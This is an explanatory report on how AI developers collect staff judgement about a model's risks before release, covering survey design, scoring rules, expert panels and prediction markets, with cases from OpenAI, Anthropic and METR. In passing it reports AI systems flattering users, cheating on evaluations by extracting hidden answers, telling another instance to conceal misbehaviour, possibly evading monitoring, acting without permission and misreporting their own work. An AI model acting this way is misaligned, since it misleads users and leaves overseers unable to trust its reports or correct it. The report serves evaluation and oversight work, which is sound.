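# Gathering what staff know about a model's risks before an AI developer releases it

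## What each group knows before a release

The people who decide whether a new AI model's risks are acceptable for release work mostly from documents, such as test results, reports by outside evaluators, and a draft of the system card (the public summary of safety testing that large developers issue at launch). These documents contain only part of what the staff know. An engineer remembers which training run went wrong, a tester remembers one odd conversation, and product staff know what customers plan to do with the model. A developer that wants this knowledge has to ask for it. The methods for asking come largely from statistics and economics, where researchers have long studied how to get honest estimates from people and combine them.

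A company usually decides whether to release a model at a set point in its schedule. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, moves a model from research to use by employees and then to outside customers, and requires a safety review before each move, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may look at the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but all these reviewers depend on the information that reaches them.

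### Who holds which facts

Training staff know what they rewarded the model for. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score highly more likely. An evaluation describes the finished model, so it seldom records how much weight each signal had or what late changes staff made to save a failing training run.

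Such details can change what a test result means. Evaluators often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it intends to cheat. If that reasoning affected the model's rewards during training, the model may have learned to leave those signs out. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A staff survey could not have revealed the error before anyone noticed it, but asking how the team checked for such errors might have shown that a check was missing.

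Evaluation staff know how much a test result depends on judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. It published all three figures but considered none of them a robust measurement. An internal slide with room for only one figure would have left out how much the result depended on the treatment of cheating.

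The people who secure and monitor a model inside the company see incidents. METR relied on OpenAI to report these, and they included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared them. It also pointed out that if later models show fewer such incidents, an outside tester could not tell whether they behave better or have learned to evade monitoring. Checking this would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not give.

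Product staff see what users like, how often they return and what they complain about, but complaints sometimes arrive where no one is looking for them. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. It reports that the company's investigations team was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for psychological distress.

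Policy staff often remember older arguments about risks. Around 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Colleagues argued in memos and Slack messages about emotional dependence on chatbots. Krueger told reporters that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A memo written five years earlier is unlikely to be in the file when a new model comes up for release.

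Much of this goes unrecorded because the test report has no field for it, it seems too vague to write down, or it belongs to another team. Some people also fear what will happen to them if they speak up.

The value of this inside knowledge is hard to estimate. Buck and Anders, writing from outside the companies, guess in *How useful is the information you get* that joining a leading AI company would be about as informative for a well-connected safety researcher as seeing 2.5 months ahead. They rank alignment training (how a company trains a model to behave as intended, and what tends to go wrong) as the most important thing employees know about. They also include how colleagues react to evidence of misalignment, which is harder to define. They note that companies compartmentalise information, and estimate that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between such a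 researcher and the chief executive, which still leaves a good deal that any one employee does not know.

Outsiders have begun to ask developers directly for the facts they lack. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured results were not misleading. In 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff "employee-like access", though it excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Journalists gather the same kind of information through interviews. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic and heard that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests, according to Exame's *Novas IAs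 já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how staff knowledge can fail to affect a release decision. The new version, released late that month, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The case is documented in unusual detail because OpenAI explained it publicly within days. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

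The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems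 such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these checks, although staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

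By its own account, OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few subjective remarks, and it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

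OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B test results looked good. It said it would give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates.

There is published evidence of action on several of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B results are preliminary but probably more informative than the scores, because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for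 future releases.

The promise faced a harder test in September 2026, when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) says the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead on tasks without asking permission. In early 2025 OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. This time the concerns came from the company's own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The lesson of GPT-4o probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since by then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems and the industry was under intense political pressure.

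Two things went wrong in this case, and they need different remedies. First, testers never put a concern in a form that a decision-maker could weigh. They said "it feels off" when they needed something as specific as "it praised a bad business plan in seven of ten conversations" (an invented example). Better questions might have drawn that out. Second, the company heard a concern but gave the metrics more weight. Better questions don't fix that, but it helps to set a rule, before the results come in, for how much such a concern counts.

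The New York Times reporting is some evidence for the second failure. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If so, some staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before launch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that testers did not explicitly flag the problem. The two accounts could both be true if the channel's discussion never entered the formal test record, but neither settles the matter. The reporters also found that OpenAI went back to a version that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the company cited declining traffic when it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult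 to contain.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

Probability theory can frame the question of whether the A/B result should have outweighed the testers' unease. Suppose that before any testing, the company thinks an update has a 10% chance of being harmful (all numbers in this example are invented). This starting estimate is called the prior. Then a tester reports that something is wrong. The tester's experience with the model is a private signal, which is evidence that one person or group has and others lack.

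How far the signal should move the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm will occur than if it will not. If a tester would raise this alarm 60% of the time with a harmful model and 20% of the time with a harmless one, the ratio is 3. The ratio multiplies odds, so a prior of 10% is first converted to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a posterior probability of 25%.

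The same calculation can be applied to the A/B test, in which users liked the update. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in such a test too. If a sycophantic version got a good result 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for harm would be 1.5, and the good result would *raise* the estimated probability of harm from 10% to about 14%. The real figures are unknown. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up data and also used such data in its A/B tests, so it is hard to see how a good result could have been strong evidence against this harm. The testers' remark, though vague, may have been more informative than the A/B test.

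### Two meanings of independence

If two testers both raise the alarm, multiplying the odds by 3 twice is correct only if their signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one tester's signal doesn't help predict the other's. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. If the second tester had merely read the first one's notes, the second alarm would add no information and the probability would still be 25%.

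Two conditionally independent signals can still be correlated. In the example, any one tester has a 24% chance of raising the alarm (60% of the 10% of cases that are harmful, plus 20% of the rest). If the first tester raises it, the second tester's chance rises to 30%, because the model is now more likely to be harmful. The signals are correlated only because both depend on whether the model is harmful. If the model is known to be harmful, the second tester's chance is 60% whatever the first one did.

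Signals that are independent outright can become dependent once it is known whether the harm occurred. Suppose a harm occurs if and only if a new reward signal has made the model more agreeable and the product also remembers users from one conversation to the next. Training staff know about the reward, product staff know about the memory, and each condition holds with probability one half, regardless of the other. If the harm did not occur and the reward problem was present, then the memory feature must have been off.

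*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) sets out this contrast with diagrams of cause and effect. In the "generated" case, the truth produces the signals, as when several people take imperfect readings of the same quantity. In the "interpreted" case, each person observes some of the attributes that together determine the outcome. Two testers chatting with one model are close to the generated case. A training engineer and a product manager look more like the interpreted case. A real company surely has a mixture of the two, which the framework allows.

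Wellman and colleagues cite Hong and Page's proof that, for interpreted signals with two possible values, conditional independence holds in essentially one arrangement, in which each person sees every attribute except one and no two people miss the same one. They call this arrangement very unrealistic. They also explain that traders who expect honesty from one another do best by being honest when signals are conditionally independent, but that a trader who can bet more than once may profit by bluffing first when signals are unconditionally independent. A method that relies on conditional independence may therefore work for a panel of testers but fail across departments.

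### Paying for an honest probability

To reward staff for giving good probabilities, the company needs resolution, the later observation that settles a question and determines the payments. It also needs a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe.

The quadratic score is a standard example. Let r be the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The score is

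1 − (x − r)².

A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to score 1 − (1 − r)² with probability p and 1 − r² with probability 1 − p. Averaging the two and rearranging gives

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is the square of the gap between the report r and the belief p. This term is zero when r equals p and lowers the expected score otherwise. Someone who believes 25% and reports 25% expects a score of 0.8125. Reporting 5% to please a manager lowers that to 0.7725, and exaggerating to 50% lowers it to 0.75.

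Squaring the distance between report and outcome gives staff a reason to answer honestly. If the company deducted the plain distance instead, our forecaster would expect a score of 0.625 for the honest answer and 0.75 for answering zero. Anyone who thought a problem possible but unlikely would score best by reporting no worry at all, so the developer would be teaching its staff to hide such worries before a release.

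The argument for the quadratic score assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, that their reports do not affect the outcome, that they report once, and that the question resolves. The question about GPT-4o resolved within three days, but only because OpenAI released the model.

### Three ways to ask

A staff survey is suited to the stage before anyone knows which risks to ask about. It can collect facts and reasons as well as probabilities, and its questions don't need outcomes that will later settle them. It was the obvious tool for the testers who felt that something was wrong.

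In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) describes how trades reveal beliefs, which the market combines into a collective prediction. In the model in *Informational Substitutes* (2017), the price starts at the prior, and a truthful trader moves it to their own posterior. A market suits a question that will resolve soon and without dispute, and on which people in several teams hold different evidence and can revise their views as others trade. One such question is whether a model will fail a scheduled security test.

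Peer prediction methods pay a person according to how their report relates to other people's reports. They suit questions that no later event will settle, and release decisions raise many of these. For example, after OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody could observe what that launch would have done.

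## Writing the questions and surveying staff

A staff survey costs little to run. Most problems arise when the organisers decide whom to ask and how to word the questions.

### Choosing whom to ask

It helps to list the evidence first and look for people second. The list should name every place where facts about the model might sit, such as the training configuration, the evaluation runs, the log of incidents from internal use and the notes from calls with customers. Next to each source, the organisers write down who has seen it first-hand and who has only read a summary. For an invented team of seven, the list might look like this:

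| Source of evidence | Seen first-hand by | Known from a summary by |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals and late training changes | Ana, Ben | nobody else |
| Offline evaluations | Chen | the other six |
| Test conversations with the model | Dara, Eli | Chen |
| Log of internal incidents | Farah | Ana |
| Customers' plans | Goran | nobody else |

If the organisers only post the survey in a general channel, they may hear from the first five people to respond and miss Farah and Goran. Those five may all think the model is fine, largely because they have read the same evaluation summary. Their agreement would then count for less than it seems to, because it rests on shared evidence, meaning evidence that several respondents have seen.

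A staff survey before a release is meant less to measure how many people are worried than to find out whether anyone knows something that ought to worry the rest. A random sample, which pollsters use to estimate the share of a population that holds a view, can easily miss that person. If only Farah has read the incident log and the company has 2,000 employees, a random sample of 50 has a one in forty chance of including her.

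Where possible, the organisers should ask two people for each source, partly because one may be on holiday but mainly because their answers may differ. If two people who have read the same log answer 5% and 40%, they probably disagree about what the log means, and the company can look into that directly.

Some questions need a broad sample. For example, whether a model can do most of a researcher's job depends on what researchers across the company do, so the organisers need to survey people who do many kinds of work, including work the model handles badly.

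### Wording the questions

A usable question specifies an event, a date and a level of severity. The question "Could this model cause serious problems after launch?" has none of these. One respondent will think of a week of bad press and another of a death, so their answers can't be compared.

The easiest way to ask about severity is with a series of rising thresholds. The survey can ask how likely it is that, within 30 days of launch, the model gives dangerous medical advice in at least 1 in 100,000 conversations, then at least 1 in 10,000, then at least 1 in 1,000. Someone might answer 20%, 6% and 1% (invented figures). Any outcome that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones, so the probabilities should never rise from one question to the next. If they do, the organisers can see at once that the respondent has misread something.

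The answer should be a percentage, because people mean very different things by words such as "unlikely". In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

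The form should also accept small probabilities, including fractions of 1%. The difference between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of catastrophic harm may determine whether a release is acceptable, but a menu whose lowest option is "under 10%" records both as the same answer.

Next the survey asks what the respondent has seen. This part needs only a list of sources to tick and two open questions: "Which of these changed your estimate most?" and "What do you know about this that people in other teams probably don't?" The ticks show how many separate sources lie behind a set of answers, which is very important when someone later combines the answers. The second open question is the most likely to bring out a private signal.

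Staff should answer the survey alone, before any discussion. If twelve people meet and a respected evaluator opens by saying that the model looks safe, the forms they fill in afterwards may contain little more than the evaluator's opinion. Answers written beforehand at least start from what each person knows. The organisers should keep these first answers unaltered and record any later revision as a second answer.

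### Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has published more than any other developer about a staff survey that affected a release decision. In February 2026, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks). A model crossed this threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who worked only remotely. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

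Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the limits Anthropic set for its automated tests, so those tests were no longer enough to decide the question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act and keeps track of its work) had a better than even chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

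Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, but this survey also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. The company reasoned that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, which would skew the results, while people who seldom use the model can hardly judge what it can do. It hoped to survey a wider range of staff in future and weigh both considerations.

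Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought it was possible already. Anthropic then contacted these last five. It explained that several had said other things that didn't fit their answers. Some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, and some said it had sped up their own work very little. According to the system card, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's headline result was that 0 of 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

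The written comments were probably more informative than the count. Respondents said that the model lacked "taste", missed the implications of a change when no test covered them, struggled to revise a plan in light of new information, and lost track of large codebases. Several thought it had enough raw ability for the job, and mentioned week-long tasks that it had finished in less than a day with some guidance. Respondents estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

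Anthropic called its argument for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. It had set no rule beforehand for how many yes answers would count as a warning, though it expected "many" from most parts of the company if the threshold had been crossed. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as the higher threshold would have required, so a mistaken survey result would have done less damage. Anthropic had promised such reports for all frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5 to avoid depending on subjective judgements like this one.

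### METR's objections

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, none of which the public had seen. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

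The Risk Report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic had concluded that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, which METR (2026) summarised in a post that May. METR thought an accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50% after follow-up and one missing answer. It dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

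One missing answer out of 16 changes little by itself, but it matters because of how the survey reached zero. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. METR rated this a minor issue and saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.

Following up only with people who gave one answer biases the count even when nobody feels pressure to change their answer. Suppose a fifth of respondents (an invented rate) misread the question, among those who said yes and those who said no alike, and would switch if someone explained it. Contacting only the five who said yes lowers the expected number of yes answers from 5 to 4. Contacting all 16 changes about one yes to a no and about two of the eleven noes to a yes, for a total of about 6. Anthropic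 had good reason to check answers that contradicted each other, but it could have checked the other eleven respondents' answers as well.

METR's more serious objection was that the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the chance was 1% ticked the same box as one who thought it was 49%. If fifteen people put the chance at 2% and one put it at 40%, the average would be about 4%, but the result would be "0 of 16", the same as if all 16 had put it at 40%. A company deciding on a release would surely want to treat those two groups differently.

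METR also suspected that the survey's title and opening made reassuring answers somewhat more likely, though it thought it proper to tell people what the survey was for. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the stricter set of safeguards that was at stake), and the opening told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR suspected that this label could anchor people towards understating what the model could do. It called these issues minor too.

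It said the same of the sample size. If 10% of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would contain no yes about 19% of the time. At 20%, this would happen about 3% of the time. Zero yeses from a random sample would therefore have made it doubtful that 20% of staff would say yes, but 10% would have remained quite possible. Anthropic's sample wasn't random, and the zero came after follow-ups, so the result supports even less. More respondents would give a better estimate of the share of staff who would say yes, but not necessarily of the probability that the model meets the threshold.

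METR also questioned Anthropic's choice of event to ask about. AI systems could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. No respondent would then call the model a full replacement for a researcher, yet AI progress might become fast enough to cause the risks in the Risk Report. Defining an event precisely therefore does not ensure that it would happen before the risks arise.

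METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of what access they had to the model and for how long. It also suggested that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Neither came from the survey, and the record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original Risk Report alone.

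### Whether people can judge an AI's effect on their work

METR also doubted that respondents are calibrated when they judge what AI does for their work. A calibrated forecaster's 20% forecasts come true about 20% of the time. This remaining objection applies to any survey of this kind, however well worded. METR had run an experiment that gave it reason for doubt.

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that the tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. The developers were judging work they had just finished and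 had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

The slowdown finding applies to the AI tools of that time. METR began a second round with newer tools in August 2025, and in February 2026 it reported signs that developers now worked faster with AI. It did not trust the new estimate, because some developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it. METR therefore decided to change the experiment's design.

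The developers in the first trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, Opus 4.6 was less capable than their answers suggested, and the case for ruling out the threshold was stronger. But their task was harder than judging their own recent work, because they had to guess what other people could get the model to do after three months of engineering, and some of them had barely used it. METR was especially sceptical of these guesses. The trial is a good reason to put less weight on such answers, whichever conclusion they support, but it is a poor basis for correcting them by a fixed amount.

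Anthropic seems to accept at least part of this. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 employees, and their median estimate was that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and referred to METR's research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026).

### The survey on Claude Mythos Preview, and what came after

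For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people the replacement question. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it skipped the dialogue and published the answers unchanged. METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of objections shortly before, on 25 March, but Anthropic does not mention any connection.

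This reporting is better, and it allows a comparison. If the one and the four are different people, five of 18 respondents (28%) gave an answer of 50% or more. For Opus 4.6, five of 16 (31%) did so before any follow-up. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, and its index of capability had started rising faster, but the share of respondents giving these high answers did not rise. With so few people and slightly different questions, that might be chance. Or perhaps answers to a question about replacing a whole person don't change when a model improves a lot but still can't replace one.

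Anthropic wrote that the results were consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level employee. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi objected that the test should be whether the results are inconsistent with the model *being* such a replacement, and he thought they weren't. A likelihood ratio makes his point more precise. Suppose, for illustration, that a survey would produce this result 60% of the time if the model fell short of the threshold and 30% of the time if the model met it. The likelihood ratio for meeting the threshold is then 0.5, which lowers a prior of 20% to about 11%. The result is evidence only to the extent that the two probabilities differ, and "consistent with" describes only the first.

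By then Anthropic's policy had changed, and the survey mattered less. The new threshold concerned AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or roughly compress two years of AI progress into one. To judge the second part, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances that had made Mythos Preview so strong, and they confirmed that earlier models had given them no significant help. A few interviews worked better here than a larger poll because these people knew first-hand how much the models had helped. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, since the details were sensitive, though it shared more of those details with outside reviewers.

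In the first weeks of internal use, staff had also claimed that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. This supports checking first impressions. Anthropic admitted that it had introduced some selection bias by following up only on positive claims, much as it had with the five respondents.

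The later cards rely less on formal surveys. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has no survey section. It says the most important factor in the decision was that staff used the model in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. It supports this with examples of failures that people had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly claimed to be watching a set of code changes when nothing was watching them, and the user kept finding the broken ones first. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list qualitative shortcomings, internal measures of research acceleration and external testing, but again no staff survey.

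Examples like these are easier to check than opinions, since each one happened in a particular session. But a collection of failures can't show how often the model succeeds. The shift also doesn't remove subjective judgement. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to employees and watched their work. It conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to make legible. Outsiders could at least criticise the survey's wording and count its answers, which they can't do with an officer's conversations.

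OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable survey. Both report tests of how well their models do AI research tasks. Both may well also ask staff informally, as OpenAI did with its vibe checks. If so, outsiders cannot see whom they asked or what the staff said.

### Expert panels

People had read the same question differently, and Anthropic's follow-ups addressed this. Researchers who study expert judgement have long dealt with this problem by asking everyone twice.

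The oldest method is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends out the questions, and each expert answers alone, with reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the spread and the arguments on each side, without saying who gave which answer. Everyone answers again, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. The final median or average becomes the group's estimate.

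The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming and colleagues set out the steps in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018). For a question about a probability, they run as follows:

1. Each expert looks into the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes is meant to keep people from fixing on one number too early.
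2. The facilitator shows everyone's estimates to the group without names.
3. The group discusses why they differ. People share evidence, argue about it and clear up what the question means. They do not try to reach agreement.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The facilitator combines the second set, usually by averaging.

If Anthropic had run its survey this way, all 16 respondents would have learned at the third step that some of them had a different threshold in mind. All 16 could then have revised their answers in either direction, and the company could have published both rounds. Someone with no stake in the release date should run the session, or it may recreate the pressure that METR worried about.

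There is moderately good evidence that this beats a plain average of the first answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments up to that time in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In twelve comparisons, Delphi was more accurate than the average answer of people who never interacted. It was less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It did not consistently beat other structured methods. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011), Graefe and Armstrong gave groups ten factual questions with percentage answers. Across all the questions, there was no significant difference in accuracy between the four methods, though Delphi did better than a simple average of individual answers.

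These experiments don't quite match the situation before a release. Many used students and general-knowledge questions, and Graefe and Armstrong chose a task in which no participant held special information. In a company where only Farah has read the incident log, exchanging reasons could add much more than it did in the laboratory, or less if one confident person persuades the others and the second round merely repeats that person's view. Comparing the two rounds gives some indication of which happened. If the answers moved towards those of a person who brought a new fact, the discussion probably helped.

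A panel of a dozen experts takes much of a day, so it makes sense only for the few questions that the release depends on. A short survey can cover many more questions and show which ones deserve a panel.

### A weak question and a better one

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of its chatbot, and the draft survey contains this question (both versions here are invented):

> Do you agree that version 7 is unlikely to cause serious harm to vulnerable users?

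It invites a yes. "Serious" and "vulnerable" are left to the reader, there is no date, and someone who puts the chance of harm at 1% will give the same answer as someone who puts it at 45%. A better version takes longer to read:

> Suppose the company releases version 7 to all users on 1 March without further changes. Three reviewers from outside the product team will read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from its first 30 days. What is the probability that, in five or more of these conversations, at least two reviewers will agree that the model encouraged a user to stop taking prescribed medicine or to cut off family or friends? Your answer can be any number from 0% to 100%, including fractions of 1%. What is the probability of 50 or more such conversations? Which of these have you seen yourself: the evaluation report, the A/B results, training logs, incident reports, your own conversations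 with the model? Which one changed your estimates most? What do you know about this that people in other teams probably don't?

The event no longer depends on what anyone considers serious, and the reviewers' count will settle the question if the release goes ahead. If the company holds the model back, nobody can score the forecasts, but answers to the last two items will still show who is worried and what they have seen. A tester who only feels that the model's tone is off can also answer, without having to name the problem first.

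Before sending out a question, the organisers should try it on one person from each of two or three teams and ask them to explain, in their own words, what would have to happen for the answer to be yes. Anthropic found out only after collecting answers that some respondents had a different threshold in mind. A ten-minute trial might have caught this while the wording could still be changed.

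## Running an internal prediction market

A survey records what staff thought on the day they answered it. If an employee finds something alarming in the incident log the next morning, the organisers will hear of it only if she decides to tell them. A prediction market stays open until the question resolves, so she can trade on the discovery at once, and she earns something if she turns out to be right. The market also gives the organisers a single forecast that updates as people trade, whereas they would have to combine the answers to a survey.

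### From price to probability

Suppose a contract pays 1 point if a new model fails its security test on Friday, and nothing otherwise. The contract is worth 0.25 points to someone who thinks the chance of failure is 25%. If it sells for 0.10, they can expect to gain 0.15 by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% can expect to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. When nobody wants to trade any more, the price lies somewhere within the range of the traders' estimates.

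Where the price settles depends on the traders. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes two lines of theory. In one, traders start from the same prior, hold different evidence and learn from each other's trades, and the price settles at a probability they all accept. In the other, traders keep their own views and the price becomes an average of them, which can be the wealth-weighted mean, the geometric mean or the median, depending on how traders feel about risk and how much they can spend.

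The choice of average matters a lot when one person knows something the others don't. Suppose ten traders are equally rich. Nine put the chance of failure at 2%, and Farah, who has read the log, puts it at 40%. The mean is 5.8%, the geometric mean is about 3% and the median is 2%. If the other nine ask why Farah is buying, the price may go much higher than all three averages.

### Why a small company needs a market maker

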